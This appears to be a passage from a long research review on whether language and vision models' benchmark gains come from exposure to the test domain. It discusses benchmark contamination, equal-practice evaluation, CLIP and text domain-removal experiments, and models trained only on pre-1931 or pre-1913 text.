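Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to a benchmark's other items but not to related benchmarks. They have good evidence that gains on MuSR extended to its other items, but only weak evidence that gains did not extend to related benchmarks, as they partly acknowledge. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, while guessing gives about 24%. A real improvement in reasoning about crimes might not have shown up on a test that hard. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but semantic duplicates had produced almost no gain on ZebraLogic that could have carried over. Because of the leak, about half of ZebraLogic's test items, including many of the "unseen" ones, had also been in the model's training data before the experiment.

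Only MBPP had a control that tested the same skill and on which scores were well above chance. That control was HumanEval, where training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP itself. As the most informative control, it gives evidence against the claim that the gains were shallow. The duplicates may have taught programming more generally, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them as varied solutions with a comment on every line.

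The evidence that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains is also weaker than it seems. The researchers draw this conclusion because fine-tuning on the corpus passages closest to the benchmark items, excluding duplicates, barely changed scores on MuSR and MBPP and greatly lowered them on ZebraLogic. But the passages closest to MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none was a MuSR-style puzzle. Those closest to ZebraLogic were mostly much easier puzzles. On MBPP, the fairest comparison, fine-tuning on the closest passages gave 48.8% on unseen problems and fine-tuning on semantic duplicates gave 53.6%, each with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

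Similarity can matter more in pretraining, where the model learns from far more text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trains a simple classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark examples, and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the corpus. Training on these documents raises benchmark scores, but some of them may be duplicates of benchmark examples, so the method doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either.

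There was no training run on new murder mysteries that duplicate nothing in MuSR. I expect one would produce much of the same gain, because the models did as well on stories without a duplicate as on stories with one.

The quality of the worked reasoning also mattered. After the same length of training on exact duplicates, accuracy reached 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning and 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote it. The models seem to have learned how to work through a murder mystery, which is task exposure more than leakage of particular answers.

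### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt had already asked how far task exposure explains the progress of language models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided their 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report building task practice into pretraining. To compare the groups at equal computing cost, they fitted

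A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and fitted the equation again. The data were about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for multiple choice and about 600,000 problems for mathematics. The table gives the gap between newer and older models, in points.

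| Benchmark and format | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, usual format | 0.1 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, usual format | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The older models gained far more from the practice, and the gaps nearly disappeared. The researchers also created a gap by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. This gave those copies an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, which disappeared after all the models had further practice.

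The ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag results are the best evidence that the newer models had practised the multiple-choice format with listed options, not memorised the items. Both tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the options together. The newer models had no advantage in that format, but they had an advantage of 11 or 12 points when the same questions appeared with lettered options. Their advantage on MMLU nearly vanished when the options weren't listed. Leaked answers should have helped at least somewhat in both formats.

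Task practice also changed the apparent rate of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy available at each level of computation, with and without the newer models. Giving all the models equal practice shrank the area between the two curves to about a sixth of its original size. It also made some jumps in ability look less sudden. Older models needed about 10²² pretraining operations to beat guessing on MMLU, but after 64,000 practice examples they needed about 6 × 10²⁰.

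The mathematics result is harder to interpret than the multiple-choice result. A model trained on 600,000 problems has learned more than the answer format, and the adjustment can't separate familiarity with a test from the skill the test is meant to measure. The finding also concerns base models released by 2024, so it doesn't show how much of the progress since then came from practice.

### Later work on equal practice

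Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, have since extended the method to 24 benchmarks, including SST-2 and several entailment benchmarks. They fine-tuned 61 models separately on each benchmark. They then used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, to measure how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. The average τ was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, fine-tuning therefore raised the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order from 76% to 88% on average.

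Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from unequal preparation. Base models that were better at predicting text before the fine-tuning also tended to score higher after it, which suggests that the practice brought out differences the models already had. Zhang and colleagues still recommend testing models without practice to measure how well they work as released.

A weakness of the method is that its results depend on the choice of practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that this choice could change one model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example with reinforcement learning, then practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers, earning a reward when its answer matches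 the majority answer among its own attempts.

In published results, versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with extra reasoning training outscored the base model by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models this practice, the gap nearly vanished, although models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 still scored higher. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. That may be too strong, because the practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the base model received much the same kind of training that the comparison was meant to evaluate.

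On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, base models scored poorly but became about as accurate as doctors after the same kind of practice. A model can therefore score poorly on specialised text because the task is unfamiliar, even when it has learned the subject well.

Giving every model the same practice might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game between developers, who can train their models specifically for the test. In this game, current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, giving every model the same tuning before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

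### Practice and the shifted test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare task exposure to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do it. The comparison suits a ranking of models, where the remedy is to prepare them all equally. A shifted test set, however, is meant to measure how well learning from one kind of text carries over to another, and prior practice can distort that measurement even when only one model is tested.

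Suppose a model trains on many rated product reviews before it is fine-tuned on SST-2. The product reviews should add little to its SST-2 score, because fine-tuning already provides plenty of practice on critics' sentences. They could add more to its IMDb score, because IMDb's long amateur reviews resemble product reviews in ways that SST-2's short judgements do not. If they raised the SST-2 score from 94% to 95% and the IMDb score from 88% to 92%, the drop from SST-2 to IMDb would shrink from six points to three. The model would look better at transferring what it learned from critics, though it had learned part of the skill from product reviews.

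In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues partly controlled for practice on the task by fine-tuning every model on the same labelled data. Unequal practice on SST-2 therefore can't explain RoBERTa's lead over the older models on IMDb, though unequal practice on other reviews still could. The problem is worse for gpt-3.5-turbo, which was given only an instruction and beat the fine-tuned T5-large by 27 points on DynaSent. Its training is undisclosed and may have included a lot of sentiment classification, on much more varied text than the Amazon reviews used to fine-tune T5-large.

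Giving every model practice on IMDb reviews would even out their practice, but it would also put IMDb in distribution with respect to fine-tuning. Practice on a third kind of text might avoid this problem. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the gap between newer and older models closed after practice on questions from other benchmarks, so the practice data doesn't have to closely resemble the test. For example, researchers could train all the models to classify hotel reviews before fine-tuning them on SST-2 and testing them on IMDb. Any remaining advantage could still come from general ability or from familiarity with film reviews, and separating these requires controlling whether the pretraining data included film reviews.

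## Retraining without the test domain

The most direct way to measure the effect of domain exposure is to remove a domain from the training data, train a new model from scratch, and compare it with a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less data would probably do worse anyway, so the amounts should match. None of the studies below did this with film reviews. The most careful ones did so with drawings, using models that learn from images and captions.

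### Removing the closest images

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for a caption, and training moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together. To classify a picture without fine-tuning, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog", one per class, and picks the closest. CLIP's training data came from the web, which is full of drawings, and it did far better on drawings than models trained on ImageNet's photographs. Many researchers took this as a sign that it could generalise to new kinds of image, though drawings were probably not new to it.

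Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether the advantage came from training images that closely resembled the test images. They started from about 200 million captioned web images, a deduplicated part of the LAION collection, and added ImageNet's training photographs. An existing CLIP model supplied a vector for every image, and the similarity s of two images was the cosine similarity of their vectors. They then removed a web image x whenever, for some test image t,

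s(t, x) > the highest s(t, z) for any ImageNet training image z

After this, the web images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's own photographs were.

For ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, the rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8%, compared with 50.2% for one trained on everything. Based on the trend among models trained only on ImageNet, a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs should score about 14%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic depictions of objects, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Removing close matches therefore lowered accuracy a little, but CLIP kept most of its advantage over models trained only on ImageNet.

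### Removing every drawing

A year later, several of the same researchers removed the whole domain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They relied mainly on texture, because photographs keep the fine texture of fur or bark, while sketches, paintings and graphics usually simplify it. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set the thresholds for 98% precision per class on a validation set. The classifiers found 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions in the same 200 million web images. The researchers set aside the remaining 64% as ambiguous and also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs with renditions.

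They then trained CLIP models on equal numbers of images. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the cleaned test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

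Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them and none on natural images. Replacing some photographs with clear renditions, without adding any ambiguous images, restored the accuracy completely (second and third rows). The loss therefore came from the missing renditions rather than from the general narrowness of the natural-only set, which also lacked collages, pages of text and other ambiguous images. The size of the loss barely changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Effective robustness also stayed level on natural test sets and dropped sharply on renditions.

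Some ability carried over from photographs, since 17.8% is well above chance. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on them. The researchers' conclusion that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation is therefore somewhat too strong, though most of the apparent robustness to drawings depended on drawings in the training data.

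The 2024 measurements are compatible with those from 2023, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a challenge to the earlier one. The 2023 rule removed images close to particular test images and left most other drawings in place. When the researchers ran their new classifier on the data pruned for all six of the 2023 test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than 11 million, were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. The first experiment controlled for copies and close matches, and the second for domain exposure. The second experiment overturns the 2023 explanation that CLIP stayed robust because it had learned more general features from a large and varied dataset.

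### Sketches of other objects, and other kinds of drawing

CLIP might recognise a sketched dog because it trained on sketches of dogs, on sketches of other things, or on dogs in cartoons and paintings. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by controlling which objects appeared in which styles in the training data. They combined a set of mostly natural images with DomainNet, which shows each class of object in photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick line doodles. They kept the training sets similar in size and always tested on sketches of the same classes.

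| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| The four other non-photographic styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The four other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
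| The four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

The gap between no exposure to drawings and full exposure is 24.8 points. Other styles of drawing closed 10.6 points of it, and sketches of unrelated objects closed another 6.8. The last 7.4 points required sketches of the tested objects. These shares depend on the order in which one adds the data, but they show that training on related data can close much of the gap left by a missing domain.

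Training on sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly lowered the score. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch must show one of them. Training on sketches of objects outside the list of answers avoided this problem. Adding examples from the test domain can therefore lower the score if they cover only some of the possible answers.

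The model clearly failed to generalize to doodles. In one version of the experiment, it identified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% from other classes. Its internal processing of doodles had less in common with its processing of the other styles, which may be why knowledge of objects in those styles did not help. How much a model can transfer between domains seems to depend on how similar they are, not just how many there are.

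The experiment may also explain the 2023 result. Removing the sketches closest to the test images still left sketches of many other objects and other kinds of drawing in the training data. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP combined what it learned from these with what it learned about the test objects from photographs. They trained on roughly half a million to ten million images, far fewer than the earlier studies, so their explanation is plausible for the larger models but they did not test it on them directly.

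### Removing sources from text

Text researchers began by removing sources, which is easier than removing styles. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) grouped the 22 collections in the Pile, a public corpus, into nine kinds. They pretrained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and nine more, each without one kind of source. They then fine-tuned every model on the same general question-answering data and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets. The table shows changes in score relative to the model pretrained on the full corpus.

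| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Questions from the matching domain | Common-sense questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −5.8 | −5.9 | −1.2 |
| Other academic text | 13% | +2.2 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | −4.4 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | +1.0 | −6.5 | −2.7 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 27% | −6.2 | −8.0 | −4.8 |

Removing PubMed lowered biomedical scores, but common-sense scores fell just as much, so the biomedical drop may not be an effect of domain exposure. Removing academic text improved scores on academic questions, while removing the web crawl lowered them by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover many academic topics, so those topics remained in the training data after the academic sources were removed.

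Each corpus had only one pretraining run, so some of these differences may be noise. For example, one set of questions improved by 7.2 when Wikipedia was removed, for no obvious reason. The study is best read as evidence that removing a source is a poor way to remove a domain from a web-scale corpus.

A small test in Pashto, a language with much less text, shows larger effects but has a similar problem. *PashtoCorp* (2026) continued pretraining a multilingual model on Pashto text, leaving out one group of sources at a time. Removing Wikipedia, 0.7% of the documents, cut the model's score for recognising names from about 20% to 10.3%. But removing news and radio text also cut it, to 13.0%, and each run lasted only 400 training steps.

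### Removing a subject from text

Later studies filtered the whole corpus by subject. Their aim was to build models that lack dangerous knowledge, but the same design is needed here. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. To keep the number of tokens equal, they trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the smaller corpus.

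The unfiltered model scored about 50% on four-option questions about the removed subject. That figure overstates its knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore also compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer separately, without listing the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on the 53 other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension did not clearly fall.

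Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to keep biology. The largest models then scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly lower on biology if the filter removed single tokens, and the same as without filtering on other subjects. The 2024 CLIP study found the same pattern for drawings, with a large loss inside the removed domain and little or none outside it.

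A comparison of two filters shows how hard it is to remove a subject from text. One filter deleted whole medical documents. The other hid individual medical tokens from the model wherever they appeared, such as a mention of salmonella in an article about water-saving farming. With the document filter, the largest model predicted medical articles as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. With the token filter, it did as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

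The measure itself accounts for part of this difference, because the second model was never trained to predict medical tokens. But it also scored lower than the document-filtered model on one of the medical exams and on MMLU's medical questions, so the document-filtered model had apparently learned some medicine from the stray passages.

The performance loss from removing ordinary text about medicine also grew with the size of the model and its training run, because a larger model learns more from that text.

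### Recalling facts and reading a passage

These exams mostly test facts the model has to remember. A film review contains the evidence for its own label, so deleting other film reviews may do less harm. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still find the answer in the text despite lacking knowledge of the subject.

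Other results suggest that filtering also impairs reading when it depends on fine distinctions. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of their models. With the filtered models, these classifiers separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as with the unfiltered ones, but they were much worse at separating neurology text from infectious disease text. A model trained on hardly any text from a domain may detect that such text is unfamiliar without having learned the differences within the domain.

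Sentiment in film reviews probably falls between these cases. Interpreting "I walked out after an hour" takes little knowledge of films, but "It makes his last three look like Kubrick" takes more, and a model with no film text in its pretraining might well miss the point. A benchmark made mostly of sentences like the first would hide the loss in accuracy.

### How fast a missing domain comes back

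An experiment from November 2026 measured both the loss from missing data and the cost of repairing it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models of chess, molecular formulas, web text and other sequences while withholding the practice for one skill. They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. If f is the share of a skill's examples that a model trains on, and o(f) is the odds that it gets the skill right, they propose that

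o(f) = f · o(1) + (1 − f) · o(0)

Here o(1) is the odds of a correct answer for a model trained on all the examples, and o(0) is the odds for a model trained on none. If training on all the examples gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90% accuracy, and training on none gives even odds, the formula predicts that training on a tenth of them gives odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or about 64% accuracy.

The formula was accurate for getting out of check in chess and reasonably accurate for naming capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter language model. It was quite inaccurate for several other skills unless the researchers fitted an extra constant.

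The term o(0) measures what a model learns about a domain from everything else. In chess, some benchmarks could make o(0) look deceptively high, as if the games missing from training hardly mattered. Some models were trained only on games without checks. In positions with a game's first check, they ranked the move actually played above the other legal replies 65–68% of the time, almost as often as models trained with checks (68–71%). A sharper test used pairs of positions with the same two moves to choose from, but a different one was legal in each. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65–78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for the others.

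As the chess models improved overall, o(0) fell from about 13% of o(1) to under 2%, so the disadvantage of training without the examples grew. This agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering harms larger models more. However, the better models also needed less data to catch up once the examples were restored.

The same was true of a real domain, the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal cut documents about Rust to 3% of their usual amount and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered corpus. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text. When training resumed on the full corpus, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Before the retraining, 18% of the short Rust functions it wrote compiled, compared with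 45% for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13% of the unfiltered model's training tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%. Smaller models trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese mostly recovered at a similar rate.

Fine-tuning can reintroduce the domain that was removed from pretraining. A model pretrained without film reviews would still be exposed to film vocabulary if it were fine-tuned on SST-2 before being tested on IMDb. Fine-tuning might then recover some of the lost performance, and the experiment would understate how much the pretraining data mattered. Fine-tuning on product reviews would avoid this.

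### Larger and newer models

The text models in these studies from 2025 and 2026 have at most about 7 billion parameters. None comes close to the leading commercial models, which would be extremely expensive to retrain without a domain. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

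Two findings seem fairly safe to extend to current models. Knowledge of a subject still depends on text about that subject, and nothing in the experiments suggests that this dependence disappears with scale. Current models should also need relatively little new text to learn a domain they lack. It is less clear how much worse they would do without text from the domain on tasks where the prompt supplies all the relevant information, because the one direct test used questions that were trivial to answer with the abstract provided. The studies also did little post-training, whereas commercial models may see a lot of text from the domain at that stage.

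### Accuracy and frequency

Removal experiments compare models that had a lot of exposure to the test domain with models that had little or none. Researchers can avoid retraining by leaving the corpus intact and checking whether accuracy rises with the amount of relevant text in it. *NanoKnow* (2026) does this for nanochat, a small model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The researchers took questions from two standard datasets and counted the training documents that contained each answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

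These questions differ in more than frequency. An answer such as "London" is common on the web and is also a good guess for a model without the relevant information. Accuracy rose with frequency even when the prompt included a relevant passage, which could mean that models extract answers more reliably from passages about familiar topics, or that questions with common answers are easier. Only changing the number of relevant documents and retraining would show whether frequency itself raises accuracy.

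Word counts are less informative, because almost no English benchmark contains many words that are new to a web corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* compares the vocabulary of several benchmarks with three web corpora, and at least 99.9% of the words in the main benchmarks occur in every corpus. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, scores do rise with the share of the benchmark's words that are among a corpus's most common ones. That share is 84% for FineWeb-Edu, 79% for DCLM and 78% for C4, and the scores are 56.0, 50.3 and 47.2 respectively. But FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages, so it probably also contains more school science.

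Counting documents shows where an answer was available, but not which documents the model learned it from. Influence functions estimate this by approximating how a model's output would change if a particular training text had been given more or less weight. Rathi and Radford cite an influence-function study in which influence varied a great deal between neighbouring tokens in the same document. This variation is one reason they filtered tokens, and it also makes a count of whole documents a crude measure of exposure.

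Another option is to compare existing models whose training data differ in a known way. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) compares models that forecast numerical series. One family, TimesFM, was pretrained largely on Wikipedia page traffic up to late 2023. On Wikipedia traffic from 2026, its models ranked on average 0.53 places better than those of a rival family, Chronos, compared with 0.09 places better on four other kinds of data. A general difference in quality between the families should have appeared on all five kinds. The researchers still call the effect of shared training data a hypothesis because they could not vary the data themselves. Forecasting page views is also very different from reading text.

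### From drawings to film reviews

The image experiments show that a model can keep most of its accuracy after a developer removes the test items and everything close to them from the training data, and still depend on other examples from the same domain. This finding applies directly to text.

They are much weaker evidence of the size of the effect in text. A sketch of a dog lacks the colour and texture that a model trained on photographs uses to recognise dogs, whereas a film review and a vacuum cleaner review share most of their words. What a model learns therefore probably carries over better between kinds of review than from photographs to sketches. BERT's success on IMDb is consistent with this, since its pretraining corpus presumably contained few amateur reviews. But it was fine-tuned on text about films, and the result doesn't show how much pretraining on more amateur reviews would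 have helped.

Text domains are also harder to separate than image domains, and even with texture as a guide, the 2024 study had to set aside 64% of its image data as ambiguous. Opinions about films appear in diaries, interviews, encyclopedia articles and forum threads about other subjects. A filter that removed only review sites would leave much of this writing in place, as happened when Longpre and colleagues removed academic sources. A filter strict enough to catch all of it might delete a large share of the opinionated writing on the web, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing opinionated text in general rather than text about films.

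The design Kempf and colleagues used for sketches suggests a way around this. Researchers could pretrain one model on each of four equally sized corpora. The first would contain no reviews, the second would contain reviews of everything except films, the third would contain neutral writing about films but no film reviews, and the fourth would contain everything. They would then fine-tune each model on product reviews and test it on IMDb. If the second model matched the fourth, film reviews in pretraining would not explain robustness on IMDb, although reviews in general still might. If it scored well below the fourth, IMDb scores would depend substantially on domain exposure, even for a model that had never trained on any of the test reviews.

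## Models trained only on old text

A developer can keep a domain out of a model's training data by using only text from before the domain existed, instead of filtering it out of web text. No document from 1925 contains Python code, so there is none to find and remove. Researchers call models trained this way vintage models.

The cutoff has to suit the domain. Film reviews would not be new to a model whose training text runs to 1930, because newspapers had been reviewing films for years by then. For films themselves to be new to the model, the text would have to end around the early 1890s.

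### talkie and its twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus includes books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues chose the date because works published up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a second model, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a public collection of modern web text.

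The two models scored similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy. talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930.

The similar scores on language understanding suggest that a model can learn much of what it needs for sentiment classification without any modern web text. This evidence is limited because even the twin's average accuracy was at most about 60%, and a stronger pair of models might differ more.

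### Writing Python from examples

Programming is a better test of an unseen domain. Levine and colleagues tested vintage and modern models of increasing size on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model solved a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All the vintage models' correct answers were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. The modern models solved at most about a quarter of the problems. They had trained on web pages that included code, and possibly some HumanEval solutions, so their lead may not be due to general exposure to code alone.

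The most interesting correct answer is a function that decodes a cipher. The prompt contains the encoding function, which moves every letter of a word five places along the alphabet. It numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5, and takes the remainder after division by 26, so that letters near the end of the alphabet wrap round to the start. talkie copied the line of code that does this and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign. For example, "y" is number 24, and adding 5 gives 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, or "d". Decoding "d" gives 3 − 5 = −2, which Python's remainder operation turns into 24, or "y".

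Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but the idea was not new to the model. Books from before 1931 explain ciphers, and certainly explain that subtraction undoes addition. Only the notation was new, and the prompt supplied nearly all of it. A model that tends to copy the example with small changes also has a fair chance of making the right change at least once in 100 attempts, and the researchers don't say how many attempts succeeded.

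### Fine-tuning on code

A few examples in a prompt give a model little opportunity to learn a programming language. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports fine-tuning both talkie and the twin on 100,000 records of a coding agent working on software problems. On 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, talkie then solved an average of 4.5% over five runs, and the twin solved an average of 5.8% over three. The gap is about six tasks, while talkie's individual runs ranged from 16 to 23 solved tasks.

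Both scores are close to zero, and a test that is too hard for either model can't reveal much of a difference between them. The scores are therefore weak evidence that pretraining on web text hardly matters once both models have had the same practice, although that conclusion would agree with Marosi and Antal's finding that a model can learn a missing programming language quickly. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) reports 18.6% on SWE-bench Verified for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 400,000 records of a stronger model's work. An easier programming test would give a more informative comparison of the twins.

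Once talkie has been fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, software repair is out of distribution only with respect to its pretraining. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can learn a domain missing from its pretraining, while the HumanEval test comes closer to measuring how a model handles a domain it has barely encountered.

### Other differences between the twins

The twins' training text differs in quality as well as date. Everything in talkie's corpus had to be transcribed from paper, mostly by older optical character recognition (OCR) software. In one garbled passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. Averaged over 63 evaluations, a model trained on raw OCR text had only 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained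 on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into text meant to contain only old ones.

Patents, court cases and old newspapers also cover different subjects from web pages, and this difference remains even when a benchmark asks about nothing newer than the texts. Levine and colleagues suspect that OCR errors and the mix of subjects explain why talkie remains behind on some benchmarks after they remove anachronistic questions. They haven't separated the two, so it isn't known how much of the remaining gap is due to missing subjects.

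Models with successive cutoffs could reduce this problem, because neighbouring models share most of their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several such families. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A researcher could compare the models from just before and just after a domain emerged. But these models are smaller than talkie, and a new domain may have little text in its first year.

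Post-training also brings in modern influence. To teach talkie to converse, its developers first used examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of web list articles. Mr. Chatterbox, a small model trained on Victorian text, learned to converse from dialogues written by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Willison (2026) observes in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run* that this weakens the claim that nothing after 1899 went into the model. The comparison between talkie and its twin avoids this problem because the twin has had no post-training, but any test of the chat version has to account for it.

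### Later facts in old text

Vintage models can contain information from after their training cutoff, although Levine and colleagues call them contamination-free by construction. In their own results, information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal had leaked into the 7-billion-parameter model, and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany had leaked into the 13-billion-parameter model. The leaks occurred even though the researchers had filtered the corpus with a classifier meant to find anachronistic word sequences. Later text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes.

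Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure such leakage. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus holds 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. For post-training, they accepted a response only if its words came from a source passage written before the cutoff, apart from a short list of function words. (Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples.)

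They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025, and first measured how surprising each model found the descriptions:

bits per byte = −ln(probability of the description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on descriptions of events before its training cutoff and 1.60 on descriptions of later ones. At that difference, the model gives a 100-byte description of a later event a probability about 100 billion times lower. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise over the same period, so the descriptions of later events are not harder to predict in general.

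A few leaked facts may not show up in an average, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. The version of TypewriterLM with the most instruction training gave the right year and some correct further detail for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later ones. When answers needed only a correct further detail, and not the right year, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The low figures for later events are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because the model also fails to recall most events from before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events about as well as legitimate ones, roughly 3% of the later events (0.6 divided by 20.3) may have left usable traces in its corpus. The same calculation gives a little under 2% for talkie's chat version.

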